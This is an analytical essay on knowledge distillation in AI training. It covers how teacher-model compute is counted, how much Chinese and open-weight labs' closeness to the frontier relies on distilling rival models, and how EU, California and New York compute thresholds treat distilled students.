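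The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's but doesn't mention a teacher. If "similar" includes distillation, the models had teachers. The team also filtered out post-training examples with "mistaken self-identification", which suggests that other models wrote some of the examples. The report gives no token counts, so outsiders can't calculate the models' own training compute, and it doesn't compare them with a model trained from scratch.

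Google publicly attributes the improvement to building Gemma 4 "from the same world-class research and technology as Gemini 3", according to Verdict's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open AI models for diverse hardware use*. That phrase could refer to shared methods, shared data, distillation from a Gemini model or all of these, and each has very different implications for algorithmic progress.

The Gemma team says that the smallest model, E2B, roughly matches Gemma 3's 27B with a tenth of the parameters. But that tenth counts only E2B's 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, and the model has about 5 billion in total. E2B also wrote out its reasoning before answering, which Gemma 3 did not, so some of the gain came from extra compute at each use. With reasoning on, E2B scored 37.5 against Gemma 3's 20.8 on the 2026 AIME and 43.4 against 42.4 on GPQA, but 60.0 against 67.6 on MMLU-Pro. In long-document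 tests with reasoning off, it won some comparisons and lost others badly. E2B differs from the older model in at least three ways: better methods, longer answers and possibly a stronger teacher. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Llama 4 and GPT-5

Meta used codistillation, a variant of distillation, for Maverick, the mid-sized Llama 4 model, according to Epoch AI. In ordinary distillation, the developer finishes training the teacher and then runs it over all the student's training text, which takes a lot of compute when the teacher is much larger. In codistillation, the teacher and student train at the same time, at least partly on the same text. The teacher already calculates its probabilities for that shared text as part of its own training, so the student can learn from them with little extra compute. The drawback is that the student learns from an unfinished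 teacher early in training.

Codistillation removes most of the compute specific to teaching, but not the compute used to train the teacher itself, which the student's database entry leaves out. Epoch AI estimates that the teacher, Behemoth, used more than three times the training compute of GPT-4, though it did not clearly outperform the best rival models. Epoch AI also mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning its plan to release Behemoth openly. A dataset limited to released models could therefore include the students but not their teacher.

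Ho and colleagues believe that Meta did not distil its small Llama 3.1 models. If they are right, a comparison between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 combines the effect of adding a teacher with the effects of every other change, as does the comparison between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 at 27B. Separating the teacher's effect from the others would require a version of Maverick trained without Behemoth.

The case of GPT-5 is more speculative. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks such as coding. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, and estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, $2 million of post-training on a $20 million base model could match a model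 with $200 million of pre-training and older post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments than the competition allowed.

Epoch AI then asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of its data. Including it could reverse the conclusion. In the illustration, the newer model costs $22 million and the older one costs $202 million. If the older model is counted as a teacher, the newer model's total rises to $224 million, and the apparent fall in compute becomes a small rise.

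But Epoch AI raises this as a question about what "training compute" should mean, and gives no evidence that GPT-4.5 taught GPT-5. Even if GPT-4.5 did help, improved post-training could still account for most of the gain. Epoch AI's comparison covers only final training runs, and it thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 because the compute used for experiments grew so much.

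### How older compute carries over

A teacher can belong to a different generation from its student. When developers use one model to write, grade or filter training data for the next, some of the older model's compute still contributes to the newer model after the company stops offering the older one. The generation after that then learns from a model that learned from an earlier one.

DeepSeek's models form such a chain. DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from an early version of R1, which Epoch AI says was built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. The compute behind V3 therefore includes some of V2.5's pre-training, which the cost figures for V3 leave out. Comparing V3 with the finished R1 would also understate the effect of reasoning training, because V3 had already learned some reasoning from the early version of R1.

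Training data can also carry over from one generation to the next. For Gemma 2, the Gemma team extended the post-training set it had used for Gemma 1.1, and Gemma 1's post-training data included model-written examples. If those examples were still in the extended set, Gemma 2 learned from whichever model wrote them as well as from its own teacher.

How much inherited compute matters depends on the size of the new model. Suppose each flagship model uses 4.1 times the compute of the one before, and counts every ancestor once. The total is then

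F × (1 + 1/4.1 + 1/4.1² + …) ≈ 1.32 F

where F is the flagship's own compute. A long line of ancestors adds only about a third. Now suppose the developer distils the flagship into a small model that uses a twentieth of its compute. The small model's total is 1.37 F, or 27 times its own compute. Inheritance therefore hardly changes the record of the largest models while their compute is growing quickly, but it can dominate the record of small ones. It also matters when compute stops growing, as it may have between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

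This sum counts operations, and an old model's contribution to ability may be larger or smaller than its share of them. An older model is usually weaker than its successor but can still help it learn. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a model of 8.0 billion parameters with help from a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher that had seen the same amount of text. The student became 0.6% worse at predicting text like its training text, but its perplexity on other kinds of text improved by 4.8%. An older model may also have solved problems through a long search, and a successor can learn from those solutions directly.

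### The same recipe with and without a teacher

To separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the teacher, a developer would need to change each independently. For the 2B Gemma models, this would take four training runs, and Google has published results for two of them.

| | No teacher | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 recipe | 44.2 | Not published |
| Gemma 2 recipe | Not published | 48.7 |

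The missing run with the Gemma 2 recipe and no teacher matters most. Comparing it with Gemma 1 would measure the effect of the new recipe, and comparing it with the released Gemma 2 would measure the effect of the teacher. The run with the Gemma 1 recipe and a teacher would show whether the two effects add up or overlap, since a better network might gain less from a teacher. The runs in each comparison should use the same text in the same order, the same random starting point and the same number of tokens. The Gemma 2 run without a teacher would take about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, 1.5% of the compute Google used to train the 27B model.

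The developer should also repeat the experiment at several sizes, because a teacher doesn't help every student equally. Training the student for longer without a teacher would show how much extra compute produces the same gain. Post-training needs a separate comparison that uses the same base model and questions but answers from different sources.

Lu and Liu came closest to this design for pre-training. They trained 24 teachers, in four sizes from 0.7 to 8.0 billion parameters and on six amounts of text from 10 to 300 billion tokens. Each taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student over 50 billion tokens. The student's loss was a mixture:

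L = (1 − α) × loss on the real next token + α × divergence from the teacher

The comparison model had α = 0 and was otherwise identical, with the same data order and random seed, so any difference came from the teacher.

The best teachers improved the student's perplexity by 4.3% on text like its training text and by 8.9% on other kinds of text. They also raised its accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 4.3% in relative terms, or somewhat under 2 percentage points. Lu and Liu also trained models of the student's size for longer without a teacher. By interpolation from those models, the gains are worth between 1.4 and 1.7 times the student's own compute, which agrees with the lower part of the range from the Gemma 2 ablation.

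Training the teachers took far more compute than distillation saved. One of the best teachers was the same size as the student but was trained on 300 billion tokens, using six times the student's compute. It scored 43.2% on the benchmarks, compared with about 41.8% for the student distilled from it. Someone without a trained teacher would have done better to train one and use it directly, as Busbridge and colleagues also concluded.

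Some of the benefit didn't require a stronger model. When the teacher matched the student in size and amount of training and differed only in its random seed, the student still improved by 1.0% on familiar text, 3.5% on other text and 1.5% in accuracy. Soft targets seem to be useful apart from any extra knowledge the teacher has. This supports counting distillation partly as a method, though here it doubled the training compute.

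The gains also varied with the student's size. When teacher and student were both trained on 50 billion tokens, the 8.0B teacher improved perplexity on familiar text by 2.8% for the 0.7B student, 3.9% for the 1.7B student and 2.8% for the 3.8B student. The result of an ablation at one size, such as Google's at 2B, therefore can't simply be applied to a 9B model.

These results probably overstate the benefit of distillation a little, because Lu and Liu tried six values of α for every pair and reported the best one separately for each kind of test. They could also understate it, because the student trained on a fortieth as much text as Gemma 2's 2B model, and Google's experiment suggests that large teachers become more useful in longer runs. Lu and Liu also used a single recipe, so they measured the effect of a teacher but not how it combines with a generation's other changes.

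The nearest equivalent for post-training is still DeepSeek's pair of 32-billion-parameter models, but DeepSeek built them at only one size and did not match their compute.

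## How much of the followers' closeness to the frontier is borrowed?

When a company compares its new model with its old one, any teacher model it leaves out of the comparison is usually its own, but in a comparison between laboratories the teacher may belong to a rival. This matters most for Chinese companies and for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. They have far less compute than the leading American companies, yet their best models have stayed only months behind. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about sixteenfold in *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026).

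### How far behind are they?

A gap in months usually means the time since the leaders first reached the follower's present level. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level, which can only be forecast.

The backward-looking gap moves in jumps, because each laboratory releases a model only every few weeks or months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. By mid-September it ranked ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released stronger models.

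Estimates of the gap also differ in what they measure. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for the closed frontier models that leading Chinese open-weight models had matched, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, which advocates open models, used the evaluator METR's data on the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Its result is reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI compared Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

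| Estimate | Models compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed, by length of task | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, late 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours, December 2026 | Best Chinese and best American, over dozens of tests | 6.5 |

For most of 2025 the UK institute estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months, so the followers seem to have gained ground until the summer of 2026. All these figures are based on publicly available models. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the Chinese-technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds about two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their strongest models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

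Mozilla's data also show that forecasts can be badly wrong. By its calculation, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates open models would catch up in about eleven months, but the releases of the following autumn suggested that the gap was widening.

### Three ways to make up for less compute

Epoch AI considers three ways a company could compete using a tenth of the leaders' compute. It could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the output of the leaders' models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the company more than it helps the leaders, since a technique that both use equally well leaves the gap unchanged.

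Chinese laboratories have invented a good deal themselves. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the data that a model stores about earlier tokens. Chinese laboratories lead the world in this kind of efficiency research, in the view of AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI. Alibaba and Moonshot have worked on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits so that the model needs less hardware to run. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, such work is much more central to research in China than in the United States, largely out of necessity.

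These inventions save compute. DeepSeek-V3's design was the main reason it needed only an eleventh of the chip hours of Llama 3.1 405B. But DeepSeek published that design, and American companies can use it too. Epoch AI also doubts that the poorer laboratories will invent faster than the richer ones. Most research compute goes to experiments, and the leaders can run more of them. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, also save more compute in larger training runs.

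China's supply of talent is a stronger argument. According to the Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, more than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the NeurIPS conference. But that count includes people who work in America, and Epoch AI notes that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI also estimates that early-career pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for purchasing power.

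Copying methods can be quick. Academics with little public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models within months. But a follower that learns of a method on the day of a release still has to train its own model, which might take three months, while the leaders keep advancing. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their work, so Epoch AI expects copying to help both sides.

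ChinaTalk gives a reason to think that copying favours the follower. Leading laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Months later, the sellers offer many of these to other buyers for much less. Unlike a leader, a follower can wait for the lower price.

Training on a rival's model is the clearest case of a technique that helps followers more than leaders, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of broad ability several-fold. If "several" means three to six, a tenfold compute disadvantage shrinks to between 1.7-fold and 3.3-fold. Epoch AI therefore expects, without much confidence, that distillation narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

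### What followers still do for themselves

A US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. In the same story, carried by The Straits Times, two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, credited Kimi K3 mostly to talent, infrastructure and resources, according to ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected*.

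People who train models tend to describe distillation as a source of data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* says that companies mostly do it to fix a shortage quickly. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils, adds that models are a far cheaper source than human experts and give much of the same quality. The writer thinks distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the real leaps in ability. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert writes that most distillation uses a model to process and refine data the developer already has. He judges the effect of the campaigns that Anthropic described in February to be very mixed.

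If this is right, followers still have to build and pay for the most important stage. But a good start can matter more than its share of the training data suggests. Reinforcement learning gains nothing from questions that the model always fails. Raising the model's chance of solving a problem from one in a hundred to one in ten cuts the risk of eight straight failures from 92% to 43%. If the teacher's examples do that, the follower's own reinforcement learning gets useful signal from about seven times as many questions. The leaps would then happen in the follower's own runs, as the Zyphra writer says, but they would still be partly due to the teacher.

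The saving also applies to a growing share of the leaders' costs. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the article carried by Hindustan Times.

### Khan's estimate

The same article puts Chinese AI three to six months behind and cites an estimate by Saif Khan, a former US official who founded the Center for Technology and Statecraft, that the gap could almost double without distillation. It doesn't explain how he reached that estimate, but his other work suggests two ways he might have.

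His centre is affiliated with the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*. In August 2026 IFP published a report that put the American lead at about 8 months and estimated that countering distillation could add about 7 more. Khan was one of the people behind its proposals, which also appeared as Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Adding 7 months would almost double the lead, but the report attributes that figure to "a US industry estimate" and doesn't give the calculation. American AI companies want the government to act against distillation, so the figure comes from an interested party.

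IFP also made its own estimate, which ChinaTalk describes. It starts from the sixteenfold difference in compute, counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this difference alone should put China about 13 months behind. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 students, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, leaving a gap of about 6.5. The calculation assumes that equal multiples of compute correspond to equal amounts of time, so if sixteen times the compute corresponds to 13 months, four times corresponds to 6.5. This is why 80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

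If Epoch AI's several-fold saving means three to six times, the same conversion gives 5 to 8 months. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on the R1 students. Those students learned from their own developer's teacher, with access to its full reasoning, and their savings ranged from about threefold to more than tenfold depending on the test.

The 13 months are uncertain too. The figures that Ho and colleagues derived from their Rosetta Stone scale give a rough check. If a follower has equally good methods and less compute, its lag should be

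lag in years = k × ln(compute ratio) ÷ yearly rise in frontier capability

where k is the gain in capability from extra compute. With their average k of 0.168 and a frontier that rises by 0.55 a year, a sixteenfold gap implies a lag of about 10 months. The highest k they measured, 0.20, gives 12 months, and the lowest, 0.12, gives only 7. At 7 months, compute alone would predict roughly the gap that exists, and there would be nothing left over for distillation to explain.

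Controlled experiments show that distillation helps, so that result could mean that distillation makes up for some other weakness, such as poorer methods or fewer experiments. The calculation also assumes that all of a laboratory's compute goes into training its best model, which is not true of any laboratory.

IFP's account has the opposite problem. It attributes the whole difference between the expected and observed lag to distillation, which leaves no net effect for DeepSeek's designs, cheaper second-hand data or borrowed research ideas. The ChinaTalk article accepts the last two as help from America and suggests that following the leaders is probably worth somewhat more than 6.5 months in total, with distillation only part of that.

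The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the lag, which has held steady at a few months since early 2025, is better explained by a cycle of distilling a new American model and releasing a copy than by independent invention. But the formula above also predicts a steady lag whenever the compute ratio stays constant, so the timing can't distinguish the two explanations. Epoch AI favors the second, because it thinks the overall compute gap has changed little.

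### The restrictions of autumn 2026

A better test would be to remove distillation and see what happens to the followers. Something like this began in the autumn of 2026. In August, researchers found an exploit that let outsiders obtain the reasoning that American models normally hide, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved to close it. Both companies also improved their detection of distillation, and Anthropic began charging for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99% less data, and that the measures may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to the article carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%, according to ChinaTalk.

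A cut of that size may still leave a lot of data. Applied to the roughly 190 million exchanges that Anthropic counted earlier in the year, it would leave between 2 and 19 million, more than the 800,000 or so examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. Anthropic can also count only the requests it recognises, so some of the fall may come from distillers hiding better. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data.

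Hiding a model's reasoning is also less of an obstacle to distillation in coding. When Claude works as a programming agent, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine, where the customer can record every step. Programs can check whether the code works, so a follower can train on the successful sequences without seeing the reasoning. ChinaTalk's author thinks Chinese laboratories have borrowed most in coding and are closest to the leaders there.

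Chips became scarcer for the same companies at the same time. Chinese laboratories rent much of their best hardware, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore according to 80,000 Hours, and the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on such rentals, and on 16 November Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. Zhipu has delayed releases because it can't get enough chips, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the hidden reasoning.

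The followers appear to have fallen further behind with the releases since then. At the start of September, the best open model trailed the leader by three points on the Artificial Analysis index. In late November, the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months.

The whole change should not be credited to the defences against distillation. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the meantime, partly in ways that count against Chinese models, so the gaps of 3 and 18 points are on different scales. Kimi K3 had already fallen from third to ninth by mid-September, before Anthropic described its new defences in October. Laboratories also need time to turn collected data into a model. Those that released models in the autumn had probably trained them largely on data from the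 spring and summer, so a shortage of teacher data might not show until 2027. A shortage of chips, however, can delay a release at once, as it seems to have done at Zhipu.

The two causes also strengthen each other. A company with fewer chips has to train a smaller model, and IFP points out that the smaller a student is relative to its teacher, the less it gains from distillation. A company with less teacher data needs more reinforcement learning, which takes more chips. So even if the followers' decline were measured precisely, it couldn't be divided neatly between the two causes.

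ByteDance is the closest case to an experiment in which only one of the changes happened. In July, before the restrictions, its founder, Zhang Yiming, ruled out distilling other companies' models and accepted that ByteDance was losing ground as a result. The company has plenty of revenue and rents a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. But according to AI Under Heaven, ByteDance had already banned distilling closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT in 2023. If staff followed that policy, the July ban would have changed little, and ByteDance was falling behind rivals that kept distilling.

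### Can a student pass its teacher?

Zhang's reason for the ban, as the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased it, was that distillation reproduces what Claude can already do, so it helps a company catch up but hardly ever overtake. The Information reported a more practical motive, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. Zhang may have had both reasons in mind. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, expressed a similar worry about imitation in July 2024, saying that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate.

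Some students outscore their teachers on particular tests. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on science questions and competition mathematics. Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its release, ahead of every American model. In April 2026 a White House memorandum claimed that models built by unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true until a few months earlier. His counterexample is Zhipu's GLM-5.1, which he thinks is sometimes better at cybersecurity.

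A student can learn from several teachers, each strong in a different field, and then improve by its own trial and error. The teacher's text can't contain solutions that the teacher is unable to find, so any lead over the teacher has to come from data or training that the follower adds. Zhang's argument therefore applies to companies that only distil. A company that saves compute by distilling and uses it for its own research could in principle overtake the leaders, and Epoch AI agrees that catching up makes it easier to get ahead later.

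Followers have an incentive to skip building the infrastructure they would need to take the lead. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some laboratories distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast". Researchers at Chinese laboratories suggest that AI systems that build their own successors may depend on such infrastructure, according to an article carried by Hindustan Times. Epoch AI expects the leaders to gain an advantage anyway, because they can run more copies of the best models to speed up their research, and this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

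Followers would also progress more slowly if the leaders slowed down, because they depend on the leaders' models. ChinaTalk considers a case in which American laboratories keep each new model private for six months longer. Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow. A slowdown through limits on American compute would shrink the lead more, because Chinese laboratories would keep adding compute.

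## Do laws and accounting standards count the teacher's compute?

Governments also use training compute to decide which AI models need safety rules. They want the strictest duties to fall on the most capable models, and developers can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists to be tested. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced, and California and New York set the threshold at 10^26.

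When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of training compute and was a reasonable guide to ability, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Distillation makes it a less reliable guide. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP of its own compute to train a student on the output of a teacher that took 5 × 10^25. If distillation saves compute three- to sixfold, the student is about as capable as an ordinary model trained with 1.8 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The ordinary model is above the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold for presuming systemic risk, but the student is above it only if the law counts some of the teacher's compute.

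| Rule | Line for the main duties | Generating synthetic data | Training the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, guidelines of July 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | Counts, unless the data are public | Does not count |
| California, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| New York, as signed in December 2025 | 10^26 and $100 million of compute | Not mentioned | Does not count, but a lower line applies to some students |
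| New York, as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### The European Union

The preamble to the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in a model's cumulative training compute, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. Under the annex to the European Commission's guidelines, a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) counts all the compute that changes the model's parameters. It also counts the compute used to generate any training data that isn't public, including data it later discards. If a teacher writes 100 answers and the provider keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If the provider starts from an existing model's weights, the compute used to train those weights counts too.

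The Commission also lets providers leave out "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". Under these rules, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student took about 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly all of it from Alibaba's pre-training. R1's own 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP is not counted. The student would be below 10^25 FLOP even if it were, so the exclusion matters only for students of larger teachers.

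The part of the teacher's compute that counts is usually small. Phi-4's pre-training and synthetic data together took about 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, using Epoch AI's estimate for the synthetic data. That is a tenth of the 10^25 threshold. Even the largest collection that Anthropic has alleged, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, might not add much. At 7,700 tokens an exchange and 500 billion active parameters (a guess, since Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size), generating that text would have taken about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Teachers that supply probabilities can add more. The annex doesn't mention this case, but the Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributes to a model's capabilities. For Gemma 2's 2B model, the teacher's calculations probably took over three times the student's own compute.

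The European Commission's position changed during 2025. Its April *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) also counted synthetic data and let providers use reasonable estimates when the data came from someone else's model, but it didn't mention distillation. Only the final text excluded parent models and exempted public data. The exemption gives developers an odd incentive to publish their teachers' answers, because they can then stop counting the compute used to generate them.

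The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines differently. It reported that distilled and quantised versions of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must take the original's compute into account. That is right for a quantised version, which reuses the original's weights, but the annex contradicts it for a distilled one. The 10^23 threshold, which marks a general-purpose model, leaves out even more compute than the 10^25 threshold. The Commission counts only compute that directly changes the model's parameters towards it, so generating synthetic data doesn't count either. Gemma 3's 4B model took about 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP to pre-train, just under the threshold. Google calls it competitive with Gemma 2's 27B model, which took 20 times the threshold.

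DLA Piper may have had another passage in mind. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where a model ends. A small model that a company distils from its own flagship might then count as part of the flagship and share its duties. But a student with a large pre-training run of its own seems to count as a new model, and most of Google's and Alibaba's students had one. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

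A student model below 10^25 FLOP can still face the strictest duties, because the Commission can designate a model for them when its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Amendments to the Act that took effect in July left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

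Student models are hard for regulators to find. A provider must notify the Commission when it expects its model to cross the compute threshold, but not when a model trained with little compute turns out to be very capable. According to the European Commission, developers of free open-source models below the threshold don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, though they must publish a summary of their training content. Many of the followers' students are such models.

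Leaving out the teacher's compute is partly defensible, because the Act's strictest duties are meant for models that match the most advanced ones in capability, and the Commission doesn't treat this as a fixed level. A student that matches a model from a year ago may no longer qualify, however its compute is counted. An ordinary model of the same ability might exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but its provider could contest the classification on the same grounds. The omission therefore does the most harm when a student is close to the current frontier, as Kimi K3 was in July 2026.

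### New York's clause and its repeal

Of the three, only New York includes distilled models in its definition of a covered model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from one of those if its own compute cost more than $5 million.

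The clause in effect set a lower compute threshold for student models. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3, $5 million buys 2.5 million chip-hours. On H100s at 30 to 50% utilisation, that is 2.7 to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly a thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold for other models. If distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of three to six, the equivalent threshold for students would be 1.7 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so New York's was several times stricter.

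The Act's definitions still excluded many students. The Act covered only supervised learning that used a larger model to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a student as large as its teacher fell outside the clause. A developer that used a stronger model to grade its student's attempts in reinforcement learning, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude, could argue that this wasn't supervised learning. The teacher also had to qualify under the first definition, which excluded students of students. R1 is far too small to qualify, so its students would have been excluded too.

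The duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a leading laboratory's best model would have made a frontier model without taking on any of these duties. The clause therefore applied mainly to the smaller models that large laboratories distil from their own flagship models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would revise it. She objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This general complaint about vagueness doesn't explain why the distillation clause was removed. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*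 (2026), defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations alone. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition as almost a copy of California's. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This rule treats two ways of borrowing from the same model very differently. Suppose a laboratory releases an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. One company fine-tunes its weights, and the result is over the line because the original run counts. Another company trains its own model with 10^24 operations on the open model's answers, and the result is a hundred times below the line. (In New York the first company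 might still owe nothing, because the duties fall on developers who have themselves used that much computing power.)

Counting the teacher's compute would bring more models under the two laws, but many of their developers would have only the lighter duties. Both states reserve the heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's legislators seem to have accepted this gap knowingly, since *California SB 53* (2025) includes their finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

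### Two ways of keeping the accounts

The laws are open to interpretation on what belongs in the count, and two published sets of principles take opposite approaches. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, would exclude abandoned versions of a model, calculations that a developer repeats only to save memory, and separately trained models that work alongside the main one. It would also have a developer report only the best variant of each base model every six months. It doesn't discuss teachers or synthetic data.

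The Frontier Model Forum leaves abandoned versions out of the compute count because information from them isn't explicitly included in the final model. That reason doesn't apply to a teacher, since the purpose of distillation is to put the teacher's information into the student. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that this transfer can let malicious actors copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. A company that worries about this has some reason to want the teacher counted, at least when the student belongs to somebody else.

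Casper and colleagues, who criticised DeepSeek's cost figures for V3, call leaving out the teacher's compute a "distillation loophole". They would count all of a project's compute, including the teacher's, and accept estimates when the teacher is another company's closed model. They would exempt freely available resources, such as open models. They agree with the Forum that practical approximations are acceptable, but describe the Forum as representing industry interests.

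The exemption gives strange results, because the same student can have very different compute totals. A group that fine-tunes Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 answers from R1 would count only the compute for fine-tuning and generating the answers, about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, because both models are free to download. If DeepSeek had kept R1 closed and sold access to it, the group would also have to count an estimate of R1's training compute, about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and its total would be about 4,500 times higher.

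This approach is a defensible measure of what the student adds to the world, because anyone who might misuse the student could already download R1, which is stronger. It is also a fair way to measure a developer's own effort, much like the marginal attribution described earlier. But legislators use compute as a stand-in for ability, and the student's ability doesn't depend on the teacher's licence.

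A closed teacher's compute is also hard to estimate. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of about 31 in its least certain estimates, so a teacher put at 10^25 FLOP could have taken anything from 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, a range that includes every line in the table. The European rule avoids most of this problem because it requires an estimate for someone else's model only for the compute used to write the data, which for phi-4 is a fifth of the total. Even if that estimate were half the true figure, the total would still be within the 30% error the Commission allows.

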